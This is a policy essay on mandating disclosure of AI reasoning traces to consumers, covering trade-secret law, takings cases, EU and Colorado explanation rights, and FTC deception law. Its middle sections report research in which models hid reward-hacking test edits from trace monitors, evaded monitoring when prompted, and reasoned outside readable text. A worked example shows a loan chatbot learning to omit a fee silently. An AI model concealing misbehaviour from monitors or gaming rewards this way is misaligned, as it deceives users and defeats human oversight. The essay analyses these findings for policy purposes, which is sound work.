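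OpenAI and Anthropic can make a good case that they have protected their current traces, because they encrypt them, show customers only summaries and ban people who try to extract them. The law requires only reasonable measures, so a leak like the one in July would not by itself end the protection. The argument is much weaker for traces that a company chose to display, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the law might still protect whatever those traces did not reveal.

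Value is harder to establish, partly because a company has to identify the secret. A million traces of difficult programming work may be worth a great deal to a competitor, while a single trace about a payday loan is worth almost nothing. If the secret is the collection, showing each user their own traces does not disclose it to any one person, though someone could try to reassemble it from many accounts. If the secret is a training technique, the company should be able to explain how a trace would reveal it.

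The finding by Javaheri and colleagues suggests that a competitor can learn as much from the answers and summaries already on sale as from the trace. If so, the trace has less value as a secret. The company would reply that training on those outputs breaks its terms of use and so isn't a proper means of obtaining the information.

Some items within a trace have a stronger claim to trade secrecy than the trace as a whole. For example, a trace might reveal a limit on discounts that a bank included in its chatbot's instructions. That secret belongs to the bank, not the company that made the model, and a marked redaction could protect it.

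A company that showed raw traces to millions of users could hardly keep them secret. Businesses can share a secret with a few partners who promise confidentiality, but a line in a consumer app's terms would hardly protect a secret shown to millions of strangers. A company that displays traces voluntarily therefore gives up most of its claim to trade secrecy. If a law forces the display, the company can argue that the government has destroyed its property.

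### Forced disclosure in American courts

The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to trade secrets. Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get approval for its pesticides, and federal law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

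The Court's answer depended on what Monsanto had been entitled to expect when it submitted each piece of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law promised confidentiality for data that applicants marked as trade secrets, so disclosing that data could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted before 1972, when it had no promise of confidentiality, or after the law changed in 1978, when it knew the terms and submitted data anyway in exchange for approval. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block the program.

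On this reasoning, a law that gave notice and covered only new conversations would be safer than one that required companies to release stored traces. But a new trace could still reveal a technique a company developed before the law, when it had good reason to expect secrecy.

The most useful part of *Monsanto* for a trace law may be a footnote in which the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the owner has lost sales but not a trade secret. Similarly, a company that lost customers because its traces showed a sponsor's instruction to recommend expensive loans could not fairly call that loss the theft of an idea.

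*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) is more favorable to companies. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. The companies had protected their recipes carefully. The full federal appeals court for the region held that the law would take the companies' property without compensation. The lead opinion considered the health benefit of publishing complete lists doubtful and the loss to the companies severe.

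The court also rejected the state's reliance on *Monsanto*, reasoning that permission to keep selling cigarettes in Massachusetts was not a valuable benefit that the companies had received in exchange for their secrets. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a 2015 case about raisins. It said the government may regulate the sale of produce but may not treat it as a special benefit, granted on condition that the seller gives up property. An AI company could argue that offering a chatbot is likewise an ordinary business, and that the government cannot allow it only on condition that the company gives up its trade secrets.

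The Massachusetts law was hard to defend because it required companies to publish everything when the benefit was uncertain. The experiments on users make the benefit of complete raw traces uncertain too. A duty to disclose sponsors, or to tell the borrower which assumptions about them affected the answer, would have a clearer purpose and reveal less of value to a rival. A trace law could also give each user only their own text, whereas the Massachusetts companies faced full publication.

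The closest AI case so far concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in late December 2025, arguing that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation, compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, and fail to make clear what it had to publish.

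In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details of training data could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in general terms and had not shown that its own datasets or methods of preparing them were distinctive. The ruling was preliminary and did not settle the constitutional questions, which later decisions may have addressed.

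The ruling is encouraging for legislators, but it offers limited support for requiring reasoning traces. A raw trace discloses the material itself rather than the kind of summary AB 2013 requires, and a company that has measured how much its traces help train a student model would bring specific evidence of their value to court. In Europe, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling requires a court or regulator to weigh a claimed secret against the individual's right to an explanation.

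### Telling a strong claim from a weak one

The company holds nearly all the evidence, so a legislator or regulator can reasonably expect it to answer these questions in detail, in confidence if necessary.

| Question | A strong claim | A weak claim |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the secret? | A training technique, and an account of how traces would reveal it | "Our model's reasoning" |
| Has the company protected it? | It has encrypted this model's traces since launch | It has already shown the same traces to subscribers |
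| What would a copier gain beyond answers and summaries? | Scores for students trained on each, and for the same student beforehand | A count of banned accounts |
| How much would the rule release? | Unlimited raw traces from programming tasks | One person's traces about a loan, on request |
| Which danger would copying spread? | A tested ability that no open-weight model has | National security in general |
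| Who would cause the loss? | Rivals using the technique | Customers who learn about a sponsor |
| Would something narrower work? | Evidence that redaction, volume limits and auditor-only access all fail | A refusal to consider them |

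## Anticipating pressure to hide or sanitize traces

OpenAI hid o1's raw traces partly because it feared that training them to look presentable would make them useless for spotting misbehavior. If that is right, a law requiring companies to show traces could push them into such training and leave both users and the companies' safety staff with less information.

Suppose the borrower opens a trace and finds the line "390 percent a year would scare them off, just give the 15." A screenshot spreads, and the company's lawyers want to prevent another. Its engineers start rewarding the model for traces that contain nothing embarrassing. The model stops writing such lines but still leaves out the yearly rate. The borrower gets the same bad advice with a clean trace, and the company's monitor (usually another model that searches traces for misbehavior) finds nothing either.

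Several groups of researchers take seriously the possibility that showing traces to users would push developers to sanitize them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) lists showing traces to users first among the incentives to train the traces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint warning by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, states that making traces visible "could backfire" but makes no recommendation either way. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum declined to recommend publishing traces, so that developers would feel no outside pressure to sanitize them. Its members also have commercial reasons to prefer that conclusion.

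Experiments support the later steps of the argument fairly well. But nobody has measured whether showing traces to consumers leads companies to train the traces, and that step matters most to a legislator.

### Why rewarding appearance teaches omission

A company that cares about how traces look might use this sum in reinforcement learning:

> reward = task reward + w × appearance score

Suppose the company rewards its loan chatbot when users accept a recommendation. The chatbot earns a task reward of 1.0 if it leaves out the yearly rate and 0.6 if it includes it, because the rate puts some users off. The appearance score is 1 if a reviewer finds nothing embarrassing in the trace and 0 otherwise. The weight w is how much the company cares about appearance.

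| What the model does | Reward if w = 0 | If w = 0.2 | If w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the yearly rate and writes down why | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Omits the yearly rate and writes nothing about it | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Gives the yearly rate | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

When the weight w is zero, the model gets the same reward with or without the embarrassing line, so this reward does nothing to remove it. OpenAI wanted to preserve that condition. At any higher weight, the model gets more reward for leaving the line out.

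Increasing the weight never makes giving the yearly rate the best choice, because silent omission also earns the full appearance score and so stays 0.4 ahead. But at a weight of 0.5, giving the rate beats omitting it openly, so training will push a model that has not yet learned to omit it silently toward better advice for a while. Light training on traces could improve behavior, and more of the same training could then teach concealment.

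The company could remove the cause of the problem by rewarding the model for giving complete fee information instead of for getting its recommendations accepted. A model can leave out a fee without writing out any reasoning, so loan advice would get little of the protection that comes from models needing to work through hard problems in writing.

### What happened when OpenAI penalized bad thoughts

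OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarizes experiments by Baker and colleagues. They first measured how much reading traces helps a monitor detect misbehavior. While OpenAI trained an advanced model on programming tasks, GPT-4o checked the model's work for cheating, such as passing the tests without solving the problem. For two widespread cheats, GPT-4o caught 95 percent of cases when it could read the trace as well as the model's actions and outputs, and 60 percent without the trace.

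The researchers then trained a less advanced model and reduced its reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. This model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, and it completed more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of this cheating. As in the reward sum, the penalty helped at first, and the model began to conceal its cheating later in training.

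The result is serious because it shows that training a model on how its trace looks can hide misbehavior, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect of public embarrassment would be. In the penalty experiment, the monitor could read only the trace, so a system that also checked actions would have missed less. The researchers also made cheating easy by letting the model edit the tests. The penalty came from software looking for cheating in code, whereas a company worried about screenshots might penalize rude remarks or mentions of sponsors, perhaps only occasionally.

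OpenAI recommended that developers not apply strong pressure directly to traces, and that they use even light pressure with "extreme caution".

### Four ways to lose information

A company can train the trace directly, as in OpenAI's experiment. It can also change the trace unintentionally by training the answers, an effect called spillover. Because the same model writes both, a model that learns never to mention commercial arrangements in its answers may also stop mentioning them in its reasoning.

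A company can filter a trace after the model has finished, removing or rewriting passages in the copy that users see and keeping the original for its monitors. It can also adopt a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

| Route | Who loses evidence | Would hiding traces from users prevent it? | Would a ban on training traces to look acceptable prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
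| Direct training | Users and monitors | It would remove one motive | Yes, if enforced |
| Spillover from answers | Users and monitors | No | No |
| Filtering | Users | There would be nothing to filter, but users would see nothing | No |
| Designs that write less | Users and monitors | It might remove one motive | No |

Traces can also become harder to monitor without any pressure to make them look good. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies rewards that measure the wrong thing as a threat to monitorability, which is how well someone reading a trace can detect misbehavior or predict what the model will do. Korbak and colleagues add that traces may drift away from readable English simply because companies do more reinforcement learning that rewards only the result.

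### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken its own rule by letting graders (models that score each attempt) read the reasoning trace during part of the training of several recent models. The graders should have seen only the rest of the attempt. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of attempts. OpenAI discovered the mistake after building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, assesses the disclosure. Redwood had seen an early draft and discussed it with OpenAI's staff.

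OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Access to the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the company's monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also cited experiments in which grading larger numbers of traces had not changed various properties of the text.

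Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, writing that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare to show up in averages. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the penalized attempts would make up 15 in every million overall. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) OpenAI's training is so extensive that even penalties this rare might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal, without changing its overall monitorability score. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3 percent chance that the training had suppressed such mentions.

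The reviewer also pointed out that the post would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers. A regulator may have to start from that assumption.

Anthropic made the same kind of mistake on a larger scale. Its graders could read the traces in 8 percent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic's procedures. The post adds that preserving readable traces had not been a top priority because Anthropic did not rely on them much when arguing that its models were safe.

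Both companies were hiding raw traces from consumers when this happened. Hiding a trace from the public does not keep it out of training, and outsiders learned of these cases only because the companies reported them. A small amount of pressure on traces did no damage that OpenAI could measure, which is mildly reassuring about disclosure.

### How well models can control their traces

Training can change what a trace contains. A model might also change its trace on request, or because it has worked out that someone is reading, though this looked unlikely in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase or avoiding a certain word.

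The models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 percent of the time. They often wrote in their traces that they were failing to comply, then continued to fail. Larger models had somewhat better control, but control got worse with longer reasoning or more reinforcement learning. In one small model, it fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them made a slight difference. According to the conference abstract of *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 percent of the time with instructions like reasoning about genetics without using the word "chromosome".

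OpenAI called this reassuring but warned that it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay that way. Six months later, control had risen sharply. According to OpenAI's controllability figures, as reported by Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol followed such an instruction 16.1 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 60.9 percent of the time.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace. The model avoided detection in some tests that pushed it to do so. In one evaluation, just telling the model about a monitor could make it write disproportionately less, according to the system card quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. These results make Anthropic's 2025 worry that a model might hide things from an audience look less speculative.

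These findings show what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI stresses that most of them come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But some of that evidence depends on detecting misbehavior, which is harder when traces reveal less of it.

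Other companies' results are less dramatic. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that control increased slightly in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length, though it described Argon as harder to monitor than its past models.

Controllability could also let developers keep information out of traces without any training. The instructions in OpenAI's test concerned words and style, but a lending app's developer could similarly tell the model not to name the sponsor while reasoning. This probably would have failed with the models of early 2026, but it might often work with a model like Astra. Traces that repeat a sponsor's instructions are among the best reasons to show traces to borrowers, and this evidence may disappear. A ban on training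 traces would not cover an instruction to hide the sponsor, so a rule would have to forbid such instructions separately.

### Reasoning outside text

Astra's traces may also matter less because the model can do more without them. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the range of tasks Astra can do without a trace "is greatly expanded". In September 2026, The Information reported a possible cause, a technique called recurrent depth. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reproduces TechCrunch's report that Astra makes limited use of the technique. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed it.

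An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed series of processing layers. Korbak and colleagues explain that information can return from a late layer to an early one only through the text the model has written. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers allow must therefore pass through the trace. Recurrent depth lets the model run some layers several times before writing the next token. If a model had 100 layers and ran half of them four times, each token would pass through the equivalent of 250 layers, and more of the reasoning could happen between written tokens.

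The news alarmed people who work on monitoring. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, didn't know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but feared that OpenAI could greatly increase the recurrence later. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, worried about models that reason almost entirely outside text. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving the ability to monitor traces was a core goal of the company's research.

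Companies have reasons to make their models' reasoning less readable, regardless of what consumers see. Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that designs that don't reason in human language might perform as well at lower cost. Keeping reasoning readable would then mean accepting what they call a "monitorability tax", and each company might hesitate to do so unless its competitors did too.

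A duty to show traces could make written reasoning less attractive to companies, because complying costs money and may help rivals. If the law covered only written traces, a company could legally avoid both problems by building a model whose reasoning never becomes text. Nobody has evidence that a company would redesign a model for this reason, and efficiency is probably a much stronger motive. But the law would add pressure in the wrong direction, away from written reasoning.

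Traces might also contain less and less reasoning to disclose. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the system card, gives very high odds that within a year trace monitoring will be unable to do what OpenAI now uses it for. This is one critic's forecast, but a statute can take longer than a year to pass, and simple judgments, such as which lender to recommend first, are likely to disappear from traces sooner than long calculations.

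Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) proposes that companies report how long a chain of computation their models can perform without readable intermediate steps. An outside evaluator would verify the figure without needing to see the model's design, perhaps through interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers. The reports would cover powerful internal models as well as released ones. A rule requiring companies to show consumers reasoning traces would reveal none of this, because a short trace could mean either that the question was easy or that the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

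### Would showing traces to consumers cause this?

DeepSeek has shown raw traces since January 2025, and one of its models acknowledged planted hints most often of the twelve in Young's test. So showing traces to the public doesn't inevitably make them useless. But the model that acknowledged hints least often also had visible traces, and the test included no models with hidden traces for comparison.

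The clearest case of a visible trace embarrassing a company is Grok 4's, which showed the model searching for Elon Musk's opinions. xAI responded by changing the model's instructions, which addressed the behavior rather than the trace. It later encrypted its models' reasoning, but no public information shows whether it did so because of the embarrassment, or whether it also trained its models to sanitize their traces.

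Anthropic's experience with displaying the raw traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is harder to interpret. That model had unusually high control over its reasoning, and one of the researchers behind the March 2026 study proposed an explanation in the discussion under a forum post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. The researcher suggested that earlier Claude models might have been trained under pressure on their traces, while newer ones were not. If so, the Claude model with the most public traces was also one whose traces had been shaped by training. But the researcher called this a guess, and Anthropic said at the time that it had not given those traces its usual character training.

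All of these companies were free to stop showing traces. A company that dislikes what its traces reveal can now hide them, as Anthropic and Google did, instead of training the model to change them. A mandate would remove that option, so the company would have to either accept the embarrassment or sanitize the traces. Companies may therefore sanitize traces more under a mandate than they have when showing them voluntarily.

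Showing traces to users could also affect training even if no one decides to sanitize them. Korbak and colleagues point out that if people who rate answers can see the traces, their preferences may carry over into later training. Suppose 80 percent of users normally approve of an answer, but only 70 percent do after reading an unpleasant trace. If one user in twenty opens the trace, average approval falls by half a percentage point, to 79.5 percent. That signal is weak, but a company may train on many ratings, and Redwood's review left open how much weak pressure a trace can withstand. The company could avoid this by excluding ratings from anyone who had opened the trace.

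Researchers could measure the effect of ratings on traces fairly quickly. They could collect ratings from people who saw only answers, answers with summaries, or answers with raw traces, and train a copy of the same open-weight model on each set of ratings. They could then introduce known influences on the models' answers and compare how often each model's traces mentioned them.

Companies' own reactions are harder to study before a law exists. Once it takes effect, a regulator could use the same monitorability test to compare companies the law covers with companies it doesn't. If scores fell from 80 to 70 at the covered companies and from 80 to 74 at the others, the law might account for four points of the decline. This estimate would be rough, because the companies would also be changing their models for other reasons.

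### Does hiding traces keep them honest?

OpenAI gave the most practical reply to its own 2024 argument in 2025, when it wrote that a developer who wanted to show users acceptable reasoning could use a separate model to summarize or sanitize the trace and leave the original unchanged. Baker and colleagues made the same suggestion. The safety argument therefore gives companies a reason to withhold the raw trace from users, but not to withhold summaries of it.

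A right to the raw trace on request brings back some of the pressure, since anyone who receives a trace can publish it. Marked redactions would reduce that pressure by letting the company remove dangerous instructions or other people's data without training the model to avoid them. The pressure to hide merely embarrassing lines would remain, because letting companies redact those would defeat the rule's purpose.

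A law could also forbid companies from training models to make their traces look good. OpenAI has already voluntarily committed not to do this directly, and its detection system suggests that a company can check its own compliance. But Davies and Bearman think outsiders often cannot verify whether a company has done this, and information about training is commercially sensitive.

Banning all training on traces could do harm. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write more informative traces improved monitorability, including in models where it had already degraded. It leaves open how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Korbak and colleagues also think some training on traces might make models substantially safer. A better rule would prohibit rewards for omitting unwelcome content and allow rewards for including what affected the answer.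 Someone would have to inspect the reward to tell the two apart, since both count as training on traces.

The record since 2024 is the best reason to doubt that hiding traces protects them. Baker and colleagues listed two other incentives to interfere with traces, making models behave better and making them cheaper to run, and neither depends on users seeing the traces. The accidental grading also happened out of public view. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all reported that recent models are harder to monitor, though none of the three shows consumers the raw text. Showing traces could still have made the decline worse, but hiding them was clearly not enough to prevent it.

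Public traces would expose crude sanitizing, because users would notice if traces suddenly became shorter, stranger or constantly cheerful. But a carefully sanitized trace looks like the trace of a well-behaved model, and Baker and colleagues warn that it is difficult to tell when concealment has begun. Detecting this concealment requires controlled tests on many raw traces, along with records of what the model did.

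Davies and Bearman would give qualified evaluators access to raw traces and relevant details of the model's design. They also want companies to publish how readable and faithful the traces are, how much harmful behavior their monitors miss, and how much reading the trace helps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish some but not all of this, and their methods differ too much for easy comparison. Several companies have already shared raw traces with METR under agreed terms, so such access is feasible, and it creates much less pressure to sanitize traces than screenshots do.

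Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not preserve monitorability. OpenAI's report on Astra drew criticism, including from US Senator Chris Van Hollen, but the company had released the model knowing what the report contained.

Legislators have some influence over the weight w in the reward sum. Korbak and colleagues expect companies to sanitize traces partly to avoid "prosaic legal and reputational risks". If an ugly sentence in a trace were enough to make a company liable, its lawyers would want such sentences removed. The law could instead attach liability to the advice or the action, and treat the trace as evidence of how it came about. In the borrower's case, the company would be liable for leaving out the 390 percent rate, whether or not the model had written down why. Companies would still have an incentive to hide evidence, but they would gain less from a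 clean trace if the missing rate were enough to prove the case.

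## Fitting a requirement into existing law

As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require consumer AI products to show users their reasoning traces. Bills move quickly and a law is easy to miss, so a drafter should check again. The closest existing laws entitle people to reasons for certain decisions about them, require companies to disclose that chatbots are machines, or forbid misleading claims. A new rule would have to work alongside these laws, and in the United States it would also face a First Amendment challenge.

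### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case on what this means began when an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk.

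As the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company sent CK a score and told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company owed her more information, but the city council responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough. When CK went back to court, an expert listed what she would need, including the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and a year's worth of other scores calculated by the same rule.

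The Court of Justice set a different standard, requiring Dun & Bradstreet to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data concisely and in a way she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The company also had to explain why the score it had sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

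A raw trace closely resembles the step-by-step description that the Court rejected. If a lender used a reasoning model to turn the borrower down and then sent them 15,000 words of its reasoning, that explanation would probably fail the test on length alone. It might also fail because an explanation must describe what the company "actually applied", and a trace can leave that out. A summary would fix only the length. The ruling therefore supports explaining decisions, but offers little support for using traces to do it.

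"What if" explanations can mislead people too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who is refused a loan and told to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again. She assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable, but with a complicated model either assumption could be wrong. The paper proposes that the lender state the limits of its advice. In a worked example based on German credit data, the advice to save 100 marks holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

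The Court also ruled that if a company considers the explanation a trade secret, or would have to reveal other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. This review procedure would also suit a dispute over a redacted trace. A reviewer could read the 11 missing words before "Suggest Lender A" and decide whether the borrower should have them.

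The right to an explanation covers only decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Courts read this fairly broadly. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score can itself count as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. But a chatbot that recommends a payday lender to a user makes no decision about that user, who can still go elsewhere.

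The GDPR's right to a copy of one's personal data may reach further. The Court confirmed in CK's case that this right covers data a company generated itself, such as a credit profile. A line in a trace such as "user is short of cash, so a bank would probably refuse" is a statement about an identifiable person, so a European borrower could plausibly request it now if the company has kept it. The company might have to disclose only the lines about the borrower, and it could still claim trade secrecy. The argument for access seems untested in court, but if it succeeded, Europeans would already have a limited right to parts of their traces.

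### The AI Act and its code of practice

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a business bases a decision that seriously affects someone on a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that assesses creditworthiness. That person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply even if a human made the final decision. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so Article 86 may have little practical force before then.

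For ordinary chatbots, the Act mostly requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require a chatbot to explain its answers.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to giving independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the models' chains of thought where available. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed. This is the nearest thing in European regulation to the expert access that Davies and Bearman recommend, and it shows that the companies can accept a duty to share raw traces with evaluators. But the code is voluntary and contains exceptions for models that are no riskier than others already assessed. It also concerns large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so an evaluator working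 under it would have no particular reason to look at loan advice.

### Colorado's law on consequential decisions

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, then replaced it before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from January 1, 2027. A legal challenge by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law covers systems that "materially influence" decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. When such a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider.

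The law leaves the details to the state's attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would require businesses to be fairly specific about the principal reasons for a bad outcome. Citing "credit score and length of employment" would be enough, but "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. A business that relied on an inference would have to identify it and the data behind it. For example, an employer might have to tell an applicant that it rejected them because of inferences about their socioeconomic status, drawn from where they live and have worked.

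Under that last duty, people would learn what the system assumed about them, which is what the borrower wants from the trace, without having to read the trace. A lender that couldn't accurately explain why its system had influenced a refusal would break the rule. Traces often omit what influenced an answer, so copying reasons from one would be a risky way to comply.

Under the draft, developers would also give businesses instructions, where appropriate, for determining "the reasoning and primary factors" behind an output. This is close to a trace requirement, but the instructions go to the lender rather than the borrower, and a developer could comply by providing a method of analysis that doesn't rely on traces.

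Colorado revised the draft rules in October, but they were still not final on October 26, when the US Chamber of Commerce objected to several of them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that letting people obtain the scores and inferences a system makes about them could help someone reverse-engineer the model. AI companies make a similar argument about traces, though a single score reveals much less than a trace.

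The revised draft presumes that a system influenced a decision if a human reviewer saw its output and reached the same result, unless the business can show otherwise. Crenshaw's objection here is more persuasive. He argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A regulator could test a lender's system by changing one fact in an application and running it again, much as researchers test models with planted hints.

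Colorado gives businesses more room than the EU does to withhold trade secrets. A business can withhold information as a trade secret if it tells the consumer it has done so, and nobody has to check the claim first. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a consumer who doubts the claim can complain but can't sue.

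California's new rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They go further in one respect, by letting people ask how the system processed their information to produce its output (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A lender that used a reasoning model would have to consider whether to include the trace in its reply. But the rules apply only if the system makes the decision without meaningful human involvement, and unlike Colorado's law, they exempt many smaller businesses.

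In lending, these state laws add less than they might seem to, because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Colorado lets lenders use that federal notice to meet much of what the state's law requires.

### Chatbot laws and the federal bill

A second Colorado law, also in force from January 2027, regulates chatbots directly. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must disclose that users are talking to an AI, estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation, and have a procedure for suicide risk. They also can't present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots likewise requires a notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human.

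None of this explains to users why a chatbot gave a particular answer. The borrower would learn that no human had recommended the payday lender, but they probably knew that already.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2023, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set standards for what developers publish about their models, such as the sources of their training data and their limitations. These disclosures might help the public compare products, but they would describe the model as a whole, so two borrowers who got opposite advice from the same chatbot would read the same document.

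### When a summary is a deceptive claim

Consumer-protection law already applies to whatever a company chooses to show. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. This holds even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone. Most states have similar laws.

An addition is the easiest kind of summary error to challenge. If a summary reads "Checking the fee page and the loan agreement" and the model never opened the agreement, the company's product has displayed a false statement about its own work, and a borrower might well skip the agreement because of it. The company would reply that one mistake by an automated summarizer is not a deceptive practice, so a regulator would want to show that such errors were common or that the company knew about them.

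A heading such as "Thinking" is a harder case because the regulator would have to show that reasonable users take the text beneath it for the model's own reasoning, when another model wrote it. Some users evidently do, such as the forum poster who misread Claude's summaries, and Anthropic's advice to check Claude's reasoning there may encourage them. In its defense, Anthropic calls the text a summary and has published findings on what traces omit. A clearer label would cost almost nothing and would remove most of the doubt about whether the heading misleads users.

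Omitting a sponsor may be the most serious case, because the FTC has long expected advertisers to disclose paid recommendations. A chatbot that recommends a lender without disclosing the lender's payment could be deceptive whatever its trace or summary contains. The FTC can also demand internal records in an investigation, so it could read the raw trace even if no user saw it.

Deception law can't make a company show users a model's reasoning. It can even discourage disclosure, because any summary the company shows might turn out to be false, and a company worried about liability might reasonably prefer to show nothing. A mandate would remove that option, and a regulator could then use deception law to punish false summaries.

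### The First Amendment

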